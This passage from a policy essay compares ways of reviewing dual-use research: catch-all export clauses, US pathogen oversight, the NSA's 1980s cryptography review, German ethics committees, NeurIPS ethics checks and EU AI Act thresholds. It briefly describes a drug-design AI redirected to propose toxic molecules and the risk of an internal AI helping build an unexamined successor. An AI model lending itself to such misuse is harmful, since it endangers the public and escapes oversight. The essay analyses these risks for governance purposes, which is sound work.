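|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 116-fold |
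| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold | about 10,300-fold |

The last row uses a newer estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, also warns in the rest of its title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the length of the tasks models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

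These figures are based on officials revising a list as soon as the cycle ends, but in practice they also need time to agree. States took twenty months to add the Salisbury agents to the chemical schedules. At the four-month rate, that would allow five doublings, or 32-fold growth.

The measurements have serious limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with answers a computer can check. Real jobs are messier, and AI systems do worse on messy tasks. As of May 2026, METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. It also found that the trend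 shifted somewhat with the mix of tasks.

The November update added longer, more open-ended work, with poorer results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in real research work, and that OpenAI's figure at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

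If Naam is right, the 8-fold figure overstates how quickly AI is changing in practice. But even on the old seven-month trend, task length would grow more than threefold in a year and 11-fold in two, which would still be a problem for the Pentagon's schedule. Task length does not measure danger, though, so a system that can handle tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as likely to help someone attack a power station.

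With growth of this kind, a list that names the most capable models is out of date within months. A description such as "any system that can complete a week-long hacking task without help" lasts, because it covers new systems as they reach that level. But testers then have to identify those systems, and METR's difficulties above 16 hours suggest that they can fall behind too.

### Molecules that were on no list

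Chemistry offers a more direct test of lists against software. In 2022, researchers reported setting an AI model for designing medicines to look for toxic molecules, which it would normally avoid. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computer methods in cancer research, the model proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them and published the work as a warning, leaving out the operational details.

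The molecules' toxicity was only predicted, and some may be harmless or impossible to make, so the study does not show how many real gaps it found in the control lists. Even if the software were right about only one candidate in a thousand, though, dozens would be poisonous. The review argues that the danger lies in how easily the group redirected the model, which does not depend on any single molecule.

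The chemical schedules would cover only the candidates that fall within a listed family. The treaty's purpose test would cover any real poison among them once someone made it to hurt people. Neither rule applies to the model itself or to a file of its predictions. Designating AI drug design as a sensitive field would have included the model years earlier, along with every other project in the field. An outcome-based rule could have singled out the model if the rule had covered software and a reviewer had asked what the model would do with its aim reversed. Four years after the study, the OPCW's AI group recommended using this kind of software to search for gaps in the schedules.

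Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, because checking for resemblance to known dangerous sequences can miss an unfamiliar sequence with the same function.

### Being covered and being warned

Catch-all clauses usually apply to a new technology before watch lists or named-field designations do, sometimes decades before. But the people they bind may not find out until much later, as happened recently with rented AI chips.

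Chinese companies rented time on advanced chips in data centres abroad. The bureau now says its October 2023 wording, "for an entity" based in China or Macau, had always forbidden this. There were visible signs of the rentals. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than their economies would suggest.

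Companies had some reason in 2024 to think the rentals were legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

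The November 2026 rule gave proper warning and allowed data centres that already supply such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. By the bureau's account, then, the law covered the practice for three years before the people involved could easily have known.

| Case | Somebody knew of the danger | Wording that covered it first | Specific rule or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury agents | By the 1990s, in Western governments | Purpose test, 1997 | Chemical schedules, June 2020 |
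| Experiments that help a virus spread | 2004, in the Fink report | The report's outcome category, 2004 (advice only) | Federal policy, March 2012 |
| AI chips rented to Chinese companies | Mid-2020s, from trade patterns | "For an entity", October 2023, as the bureau now reads it | Rule of November 2026 |
| Poisons designed by AI | 2022 study | Purpose test, once someone makes one | OPCW group's advice, March 2026 |

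General wording came first in three of the four cases, but it failed in the virus case because the scientists had no prohibited purpose. The early warnings came from people who had looked at the science or the market: the Fink committee, the 2022 researchers and, to some extent, the officials who wrote "AI cloud technologies" in 2018. The committee and the researchers could only advise, and the officials' department, which could impose controls, took years to write a specific rule on rented chips. These four cases are a small sample, and all of them became famous. Cases in which a clause worked or a warning proved groundless rarely make the news.

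### Evidence that would settle it

Governments already hold some of the missing evidence. Each time officials add an item to a control list, they could search their files for the first time they used a catch-all clause to stop a similar item. If that was typically three or four years earlier, the clauses would have given officials early warning, even if the public heard nothing. If officials had almost never used a clause on the item before listing it, the clause's coverage of the new technology had little practical effect. Governments could publish the average gap without identifying any buyer.

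A survey could show whether broad wording warns the people it binds. Researchers could ask data-centre operators how they understood the 2023 chip rule before the 2026 rule came out, and check their answers against contracts and legal advice from the time, because their memories may have changed since. If most had believed that renting to Chinese companies was forbidden, the complaint about notice would be much weaker.

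The best test would be to have an office that names fields, a group that drafts outcome categories and a standing panel of scientists each write down, in the same month, what they would flag in AI, and give their answers to a neutral party. Two years later, judges who had not taken part would compare the answers with what had happened. They would also count the harmless work each answer flagged, since an answer of "all machine learning" would catch everything and be useless. Two years would be too short for this test in most fields, but at the four-month rate it would allow six doublings.

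## Whether reviewers can apply broad criteria consistently

A broad criterion may cover a new technology in time and still work badly if reviewers disagree about the same proposal. Whether a scientist can go ahead would then depend on who reviewed her proposal. American oversight of biology is a good place to look for evidence, because officials have applied both a list and a general definition to the same projects since 2012.

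Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a set of slides for NIH's outside advisers, describes the 2012 policy as three steps. Reviewers check the list of agents, then the list of effects, and finally the general definition of dual-use research of concern. The first step is quick, but the last requires reviewers to form an opinion about what others might do with the results. Amy Patterson, then NIH's associate director for science policy, warned that this was "more of a judgment call" than reviewing research on animals or human volunteers. She added that scientists' usual training doesn't teach them to assess how someone could misuse their work.

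### What the government has counted

| What officials counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects with experiments that fell under the 2014 funding pause | 21 |
| NIH-supported proposals and projects using the listed agents, December 2017 to June 2024 | About 200 to 300 a year |
| How many of those were dual-use research of concern | Not published |
| Plans under the 2012 policy that asked researchers to leave details out of a paper, to June 2017 | None reported |
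| Projects sent to the health department for special review, 2017 to July 2025 | 4 |

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) gives the yearly figure, which counts projects that passed the first step, where reviewers have little room to disagree. Agencies report the results of the later steps to the president's homeland security adviser but not to the public. The public therefore knows roughly how many projects used a listed agent, but not how many of those projects the reviewers thought were dangerous.

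The White House reported no cases of withheld details to the National Academies, which is surprising given the fight over the bird flu papers. It could be that no later project needed details withheld, or that officials were reluctant to ask after that fight.

The last row concerns the 2017 framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are roughly microbes that might cause a pandemic and that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department office that coordinates these reviews, describes all four cases. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had approved before the 2014 pause and referred in 2018. The department's reviewers accepted both with changes. NIH referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024, and the reviewers would not accept the riskiest parts of either as proposed. The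 2019 project went ahead without those parts, but the 2024 project consisted mainly of such work and was not funded.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the 2019 case differently. GAO reports that the reviewers found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. Both accounts could describe the same conditional answer. But a virologist looking for a precedent would conclude from GAO's account that such work can go ahead with precautions, and from the other account that it can't.

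### One phrase, several thresholds

Under the framework, a funding agency had to refer a proposal if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. In 2023 GAO found that the health department had never set a standard for that phrase. The framework cited examples in a 2016 report by the government's biosecurity advisers, but the examples mostly repeated the definition.

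An expert told the auditors that one reader might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and another might take it to mean certain. An experiment with a 70% chance of producing such a virus would go to review under the first reading but not the second.

Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Health department and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) officials accepted that the definition was subjective and thought more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet NIH's infectious disease institute, which had made every referral up to then, had written separate guidance advising staff to err on the side of inclusion. Under that advice, a cautious officer might also refer an experiment with a 20% chance.

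This is evidence that people understood the phrase differently, but it does not show how often the difference changed a decision. The auditors interviewed officials and ten outside experts but did not have several reviewers assess the same proposals. They recommended that the department write down a standard, which it had not done by December 2025. The 2026 policy has since replaced the framework with new thresholds, one of which also lacks a definition.

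Reviewers could become more consistent by studying earlier decisions, but they had little to study under the framework. It set out eight criteria for judging a referred project, including that the research be "ethically justifiable", but the department did not publicly explain how its reviewers applied them. It also kept the reviewers' identities secret. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but a weaker one to withhold the reviewers' qualifications and how they weigh each criterion. GAO recommended publishing what was not sensitive.

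### Eighteen experts and the same paper

The government's biosecurity board once voted on a case that is now public. In late 2011 it unanimously recommended publishing the two bird flu papers only without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions, backing one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6.

The change of mind isn't good evidence of inconsistency. By March the authors had added data and explained that one of the viruses was not highly lethal when it spread through the air. Members also had unpublished information on the disease and a classified briefing, according to Patterson, and they knew that the government had no power to make anyone withhold the details.

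The split is more informative because all 18 members voted on the same manuscript. Two members picked at random had only about a 53% chance of having voted the same way. But this was one vote on an exceptionally hard case, and reviewers may disagree much less on routine files.

Experts who agree about the risks of research can also reach different decisions when they must weigh those risks against its benefits. For its 2026 report, GAO interviewed eight specialists about research that makes microbes more dangerous to people. Seven said it can pose safety and security risks, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

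In a borderline case from the same report, the auditors looked at experiments on a self-spreading vaccine intended to wipe out Ebola in African wildlife. They noted that the work didn't make Ebola more likely to pass from animals to people, but counted it as research of concern because it increased the infectiousness of a microbe that can infect humans. Another careful reader could have excluded the work because it didn't make Ebola more likely to reach people.

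### Why a low count is hard to read

Four referrals in more than seven years may mean that the framework was well targeted. It was meant for a small number of projects, and it excluded natural viruses, disease surveillance and growing virus strains for vaccines. The CDC told GAO that it had received no requests to fund work covered by the framework by September 2022. ASPR, which pays for the development of vaccines and drugs, does not fund gain-of-function research.

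Researchers may also have kept their work out of the count. According to GAO, a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute looks at risky proposals before any referral, and scientists can then go through the department's review, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. The four would not include reckless experiments that were rightly removed at this stage, or useful ones that scientists removed because they didn't want to wait.

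Officials may instead have missed cases, since the department's reviewers could examine only what an agency sent them. Every referral by 2022 came from just one of NIH's 27 institutes and centers, but this is weak evidence of missed cases because that institute supports most of the relevant research.

Better records from the earlier stage would help separate these explanations. The institute could publish how many proposals its committee considered each year, how many scientists changed their plans, and whether they did so for safety or to avoid delay. ASPR and CDC officials told the auditors that they would support publishing general figures, such as the number of proposals turned down because of risk. Food and Drug Administration officials said their agency didn't publish such information because it wasn't required to. They also said it had never refused a pathogen project because of research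 risks, which could also have several explanations.

The number of reviews can also change when a policy's wording does. COGR, an association of research institutions, pointed out that the 2024 policy would have covered work with small amounts of certain toxins, which the older policies exempted. A university could have reported a jump in reviews without starting any new experiments.

### Counting catch-all cases

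A count of export decisions under catch-all clauses would be even harder to interpret. The number of licences for listed goods depends largely on how many of those goods a country sells. A catch-all case begins only when an exporter or official learns something about the buyer, so the total also depends on how closely people check buyers.

Countries can refuse different numbers of unlisted exports even if their licensing officers judge the same facts in the same way. If one country refuses 40 in a year and its neighbour refuses two, the neighbour may have fewer firms that make useful equipment, or its intelligence service may share less with the licensing office. An official may also have telephoned a firm, which dropped the sale before there was anything to refuse. In the EU, totals could be higher in countries whose national law also covers suspicion.

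A fairer comparison would give licensing offices in several countries the same invented file, such as an order for unlisted pumps with a vague delivery address, and ask each whether it would require a licence and whether it would grant one. Researchers could then repeat the exercise with every office applying the same knowledge standard, so that any remaining disagreement would reflect differences in judgement rather than law.

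### Three invented AI proposals

The same approach works for AI research. Everything in this example is invented, though the rules resemble real ones. Three teams apply for grants:

- A university group wants to train a model that designs proteins to neutralise snake venom, and will let anyone download it.
- A laboratory wants to build a system that plans, writes and runs machine-learning experiments overnight, with no person approving each one.
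- A small team has an idea for cutting the computation needed to train any model by 90%.

Several reviewers separately apply four rules. The control list covers samples of dangerous microbes and the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which is more than any of the teams will use. The named field is machine learning, and the rule follows Canada in distinguishing between advancing a technology and merely using it. The catch-all clause applies if the applicant knows, or officials have told her, that someone intends to use the results for weapons. The outcome test applies if others could directly misapply the foreseeable results to cause large-scale harm.

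| Proposal | Control list | Named field | Catch-all clause | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Agree: no | Split | Agree: no | Split |
| Self-running experiments | Agree: no | Agree: yes | Agree: no | Split |
| Cheaper training method | Agree: no | Agree: yes | Agree: no | Mostly no |

Reviewers would probably disagree about whether the named field covers the protein model, because the team will adapt an existing kind of model to a new purpose. A computer scientist on the panel may see that as using machine learning, while a biologist may see it as advancing machine learning.

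The outcome test divides reviewers for a different reason. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) treat designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and producing a dangerous organism as separate achievements. A reviewer who thinks this way will say that a venom project is many steps from a weapon. Another may remember that researchers used a drug-design model to design poisons within hours, and worry about a protein-design model that anyone can download and repurpose.

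Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers have not agreed on which abilities of AI models are the most dangerous, so reviewers have no settled boundary to apply. The review cites an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and how freely people could get it. Of the tools rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a type of tool is safe just because similar ones are already public.

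The panel disagrees about what counts as the result of the self-running laboratory. One reviewer judges the proposed system, which will adjust small image classifiers overnight, while her colleague judges what the same design could do with a larger model and more computing power, which may be what the team hopes to find out.

Most reviewers would pass the cheaper training method, since it helps every kind of model equally and the word "directly" excludes such general help. But developers who adopted it could train equally capable models below the control list's threshold. Of all the proposals, this method would weaken the list most, yet the list doesn't include it, and the rule most likely to catch it probably wouldn't stop it.

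Reviewers agree unanimously in the catch-all column only because the files contain no warning signs. If a file included a letter of support from a company with a military owner, reviewers would disagree about whether the applicant now "knows" something. They agree perfectly under the control list because it flags nothing, and they would also agree perfectly under a rule that no research ever needs review. Reviewers can be consistent and wrong, so any test of agreement also needs some cases where the right answer is known.

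### How to measure agreement

The basic test of consistency is a blind double review, in which two panels judge the same proposals without seeing each other's answers. Funders could use old applications with the names removed. Because dangerous projects are rare, a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each read 300 proposals and flag six, but only three of the six are the same. They agree on 294 proposals, or 98%, but they would have agreed on about 96% if each had flagged six at random.

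Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. With so few flagged files, the figure could change a lot if one reviewer changed her mind about one proposal. A better test would include many more borderline cases than a normal year brings.

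To test whether the wording of a criterion causes reviewers to disagree, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to groups that get the same proposals but different thresholds, such as "reasonably anticipated", "more likely than not" or "non-trivial likelihood". Another group could get the first phrase along with ten worked examples. If the examples improved agreement more than changing the phrase did, officials should spend less time on definitions and more on publishing past decisions. NIH made a start in June 2025, when it began requiring universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings, so researchers can at least look for similar experiments that committees treated differently.

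The audits in the 2026 policy could become a test of this kind with little extra work. Because they cover only "no" answers, the auditors know the scientist's answer before they start. If officials mixed in some projects where the scientist had answered "maybe", and removed the answers, each audit would be a blind second opinion. Officials could also add a few invented proposals that a separate panel had agreed were dangerous, which would give a direct estimate of missed cases.

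Giving some reviewers the same files again six months later would also be useful. If a reviewer disagrees with her own earlier answers about as often as with her colleagues', the problem is probably not that people read the rule differently. Having several people judge each file and combining their answers would then help more than redrafting the rule again.

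## How scientists' own institutions could review AI research

Scientists can start reviewing their own field without waiting for a law. A university can send a project to a committee before it begins, and a conference can turn down a paper, which matters in AI because much of the field publishes at conferences. The reviewers usually understand the work. But these bodies often have little power over anyone who chooses not to take part.

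### When cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA

The nearest precedent in computing is cryptography. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had the leading American expertise. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of a new kind of encryption, and three researchers at MIT soon turned them into a working system called RSA. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the MIT team offered its report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests.

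The government had already missed one chance to intervene. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's three inventors, developed it with money from a grant whose application the NSA had reviewed and approved. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson report, describes several disputes over cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional society that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The symposium went ahead. Patent officials ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, then withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also sought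 a law to restrict such research but failed to win support in Congress.

In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies. The NSA wanted compulsory controls. According to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984), the agency's proposals would have made it a crime to publish certain work without a licence.

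The group rejected mandatory review, partly because its members had not sought security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would choose the subjects to cover after consulting the technical societies, and would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Authors would not have to submit their papers or accept the NSA's advice.

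Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

### How many papers, and why it faded

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. By 1984 the total was about 200, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 report for Congress, *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*. The NSA said it had challenged nine of these, and that the authors had changed six and withdrawn three.

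In 1984 Pierce thought the system had failed, and quoted a 1982 book that said researchers had all but ignored it. This is hard to accept given the size of the field, which Wallerstein put at a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. At that rate, 200 papers in three or four years would be more than half of everything published. Pierce's evidence dates from the system's first months, though he was right that many cryptographers disliked the arrangement on principle.

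In ACM (1994), a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, found that the two-year experiment was still running after fourteen years. The NSA had made few requests, and the panel saw no lasting harm to research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also describes the procedure as still in effect. But Inman told Stanford Magazine that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both accounts could be true if the NSA kept inviting papers after most authors had stopped sending them.

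The NSA also had doubts, because authors submitted papers to the agency and a journal at the same time, so a paper could already be in other people's hands before the agency objected. MIT routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA on the same day as to outside experts. The agency worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, a breakthrough that might slip through and do serious damage. Cooperation from a few dozen authors would not have reassured it, because one who refused could publish such a paper.

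Inman's later opinion raises a harder problem for any such review. The reviewers knew how publication might hurt the agency's eavesdropping, but were slower to see how it could improve everyone else's security. Inman recalled that the researchers' methods caught on much more slowly than he had expected, so the agency met less encrypted foreign traffic than it had projected. He also told Stanford Magazine that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could supply encryption good enough to protect companies and government, since foreign thieves had stolen parts of the design of the F-35 fighter.

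The scientists weren't neutral either. Hellman admitted that at the height of the dispute he had thought more about the impact he would have than about what was right, although he still thinks he would have done most of it again. An appeal committee with outside members is a sensible answer to this problem. In the study group's design, the White House chose most of the committee's members, so it was independent of the NSA but not of the government.

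### Why AI would be harder

Wallerstein listed three features of cryptography that other sciences lacked: a small field whose researchers mostly knew each other, an agency that was expert in the subject because it used cryptography every day, and few problem papers. AI is certainly not a small field. NeurIPS, one of its largest conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Spending one hour on each within six weeks would require more than 80 full-time security reviewers.

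A narrower trigger would cut that number and might also persuade more people to take part. Pierce compares several earlier attempts at voluntary secrecy in the United States. In the First World War the government asked reporters to follow its rules on what to print, but publications that had not joined printed the information. In the 1950s the Commerce Department asked businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, with little success. The Office of Censorship in the Second World War did better with a narrow code that named the kinds of military information an enemy could use. The war must have helped too, but an AI researcher would find it easier to comply with a request for "methods for getting round a model's safety training" than with a request for "anything sensitive".

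### Germany's local committees

Germany has tried a broad trigger for review with a much lighter procedure. Its constitution protects freedom of research, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe as a permanent counterweight to arguments from risk and benefit. In 2014, after the bird flu dispute, the German Ethics Council called for legislation on dangerous biological research. The DFG, the country's main funder of basic research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, preferred to let scientists govern themselves. That year they published recommendations, which they revised in 2022, and set up a Joint Committee to put them into practice.

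The recommendations use a single definition for every discipline, with no list of agents or fields. Research is of concern if other people could directly misuse its results to do significant harm to things such as life, health, freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Besides germs, the examples include industrial robots, which might help someone build war robots, and speech recognition, which might help someone monitor conversations.

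A researcher with doubts about a project can take it to her university's or institute's ethics committee, which has members from several disciplines. The committee gives an opinion, but she normally remains responsible for the decision. The Joint Committee supports the local committees and doesn't license projects. The DFG adds some pressure by expecting grant applicants to address dual-use risks. Local review has more force in the United States, where the July 2026 policy requires institutions to set up review entities for some biology research.

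Suppose a German medical team wants to train a model that detects early Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. The same model might identify a protester whose face is covered. A local committee could advise the team to leave out the part that matches a walk to a named person, and to share the videos only with other hospitals. It could do this before the team collected any data, without anyone having to add "gait recognition" to a list. The definition also needs little revision as methods change, because the harms it describes stay the same.

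The plan depends on someone on the team thinking of the protester. Researchers who see no danger in their work have no reason to consult anyone, yet a review would help them most. A committee at a small university might also see only one AI project a year, too few to develop a consistent approach. It would help if local committees shared short, anonymous accounts of their AI cases, so that a committee in Kiel could find out how one in Munich had handled a similar model.

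### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including possible harms, and allowing reviewers to flag papers for people with expertise in ethics. The organisers rejected only a handful of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues at Northwestern University later studied the statements and found that authors varied in how specifically they described the consequences of their work. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues gathered the statements from all the papers accepted that year and concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion. An author in 2020 had little to gain from describing a serious danger in her own paper, and reviewers had little to compare her statement with.

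In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Under the 2025 rules, papers submitted without a completed checklist were rejected without review. Authors had to say whether the work followed the conference's code of ethics, whether the paper discussed harmful effects on society, and whether they had put safeguards on any released model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. An honest "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. Reviewers could still refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who commented on it, but the conference's chairs decided whether to accept it.

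The code covers subjects from the treatment of people who take part in experiments to surveillance and weapons, so whether a paper is flagged depends on the judgement of whichever reviewer reads it. Two reviewers may well differ. In 2021 the conference sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. Organisers could measure disagreement over ethics flags in the same way.

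The conference can also change its rules every year, far faster than a treaty body can. But it reviews a paper only after the experiment is over, when the researchers may already have posted the paper online, as NeurIPS allows. Rejection then denies them a publication credit but leaves the method public. The NSA had a similar complaint about simultaneous review of cryptography manuscripts, but the problem is worse here because those manuscripts went first to only a few journal referees.

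At this stage, ethics reviewers can still ask authors to restrict access to a model they haven't released. The checklist can also influence authors who read it a year earlier, while planning the work, although it is hard to measure how many do.

### Rewriting the biology categories for AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose a fuller trigger for review. They take the seven effects that the American biosecurity board listed for life-science research in 2007 and write a version of each for generative AI.

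| Effect in biology | Version for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps people make persuasive disinformation, deepfakes or stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or vaccines | Outruns countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Makes digital systems behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| Spreads more easily | Disguises malicious code or intent, and produces text faster than people can control |
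| Infects new hosts | Makes attacks cheap enough for many more people to carry out |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people dependent on AI output and less able to trust information |
| Creates a new agent or revives an old one | Leads to new kinds of harm, or automates known ones such as phishing |

Under the proposal, research on generative AI, including language models, counts as dual-use research of concern. This is a weakness, because the biological categories are useful only if most biology falls outside them. A virologist can say that her experiment won't help a virus spread, but nearly every paper on language models makes them a little cheaper or more capable, so nearly every paper would fit the fifth row. The outcome-based category would then act as a named-field designation for a field that already produces thousands of papers a year.

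The categories would work better if they described what a particular project adds. A committee could ask whether a new technique would let someone run a phishing campaign they couldn't run with existing free models, and how much it would cut the cost. Most papers would pass quickly. The proposal to grade research on deceptive AI by level comes closer to this because it separates stronger cases from weaker ones within a single subject.

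Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge drawbacks to their own proposal. Review could stop researchers from putting models online, and it would burden less established teams most. They also think the biosecurity board's recommendations had little lasting effect on biologists, partly because of their wording. Scientists had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard better suited to a legal hearing than a laboratory. Since a language model has no single purpose, a committee would also struggle to say what benefit it should weigh against the risks.

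They answer that calling the research dual-use has political value even if it doesn't lead to strict rules, because it would make politicians and scientists discuss the technology's effects. That is probably true, but it is a reason to hold a debate, and a researcher might reasonably want a better reason to fill in the forms. Their practical recommendations would be more useful to her. They want independent people to try to make a model misbehave, and developers to publish the results alongside the model. They also want written rules on who is responsible for what, so that a model's designer isn't held responsible for everything other people later do with it.

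### Work that nobody submits

Oversight tied to government grants doesn't cover companies that pay for their own research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention self-regulation as an alternative but leave open whether it can work for private companies, which also promote risky products.

The cryptography review is a partly encouraging precedent because it covered work that the government had not funded. But the researchers wanted to publish, and they knew that the agency had asked for a law and might try again. The German scientists also set up their committees when an official body was calling for legislation. Scientists seem more willing to take part in voluntary review when the likely alternative is a stricter rule imposed from outside, so its success depends partly on governments.

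Conferences have some influence over companies, because AI researchers value publication and employers use it to recruit them. Medical journals already refuse many studies of human patients unless an ethics committee approved the work before it began. A conference could ask for the same approval for a few kinds of AI research, such as work on systems that attack computers, and accept a company's own committee if it included outsiders. That would move the review to the start of the project without any new law. However, it would only cover work that the company hopes to publish, and a company that has found a much better way to train its models will probably want to keep it secret.

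## How governments and international bodies could review AI research

If the law covers the work, a government can review research that a company never submits to a conference. It can demand the company's files, fine it for a false answer and keep its model off the market. Like any other reviewer, it has to settle what triggers a review, who decides, what happens after the decision and how the trigger is changed. The European Union has settled all of this in law, though the law mostly doesn't apply to research.

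### What the AI Act leaves to researchers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts research in two ways, according to *Article 2* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It excludes models and systems developed and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes any research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into use, except tests in real-world conditions. Prototyping before release is exempt as well, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The lawmakers' stated reasons, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, were to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

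If a university group trains a language model to test a theory of learning, discovers that the model is very good at breaking into computers, and never lets anyone outside the group use it, the Act does not require the group to report anything.

The law is less clear about a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls this an open question. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service, including by supplying it "for own use in the Union". On Pistillo's reading, the Act covers internal use unless the company built and used the system solely for scientific research. A model that helps a company's lawyers as well as its researchers would therefore be covered. A model built only to run AI experiments might be exempt, although many people consider this one of the most dangerous uses because the model could help build a stronger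 successor that no outsider has examined.

### A threshold and a way round it

The EU's AI Act is stricter with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, if they carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the cancelled American rule on model weights.

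The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. A company that books a large cluster in March for a three-month run probably knows then that its model will meet the threshold, so the Commission should learn of the model before training is finished. The developer can argue that its model is a harmless exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

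The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It says the criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools. In a separate answer about AI agents, it adds that autonomy can be decisive. A small model could therefore qualify if a clever training method made it very capable. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can look up even the models that officials designated using their judgement.

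The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Unlike the American rule, the Act applies these duties even to models that anyone can download. But it doesn't require anyone to get permission before starting research.

The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold, add other thresholds and rewrite the criteria without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member governments can object. This process is slower than the automatic adjustment in the American rule, but a company can't trigger a change by releasing an open model.

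### Sixty experts who can raise an alarm

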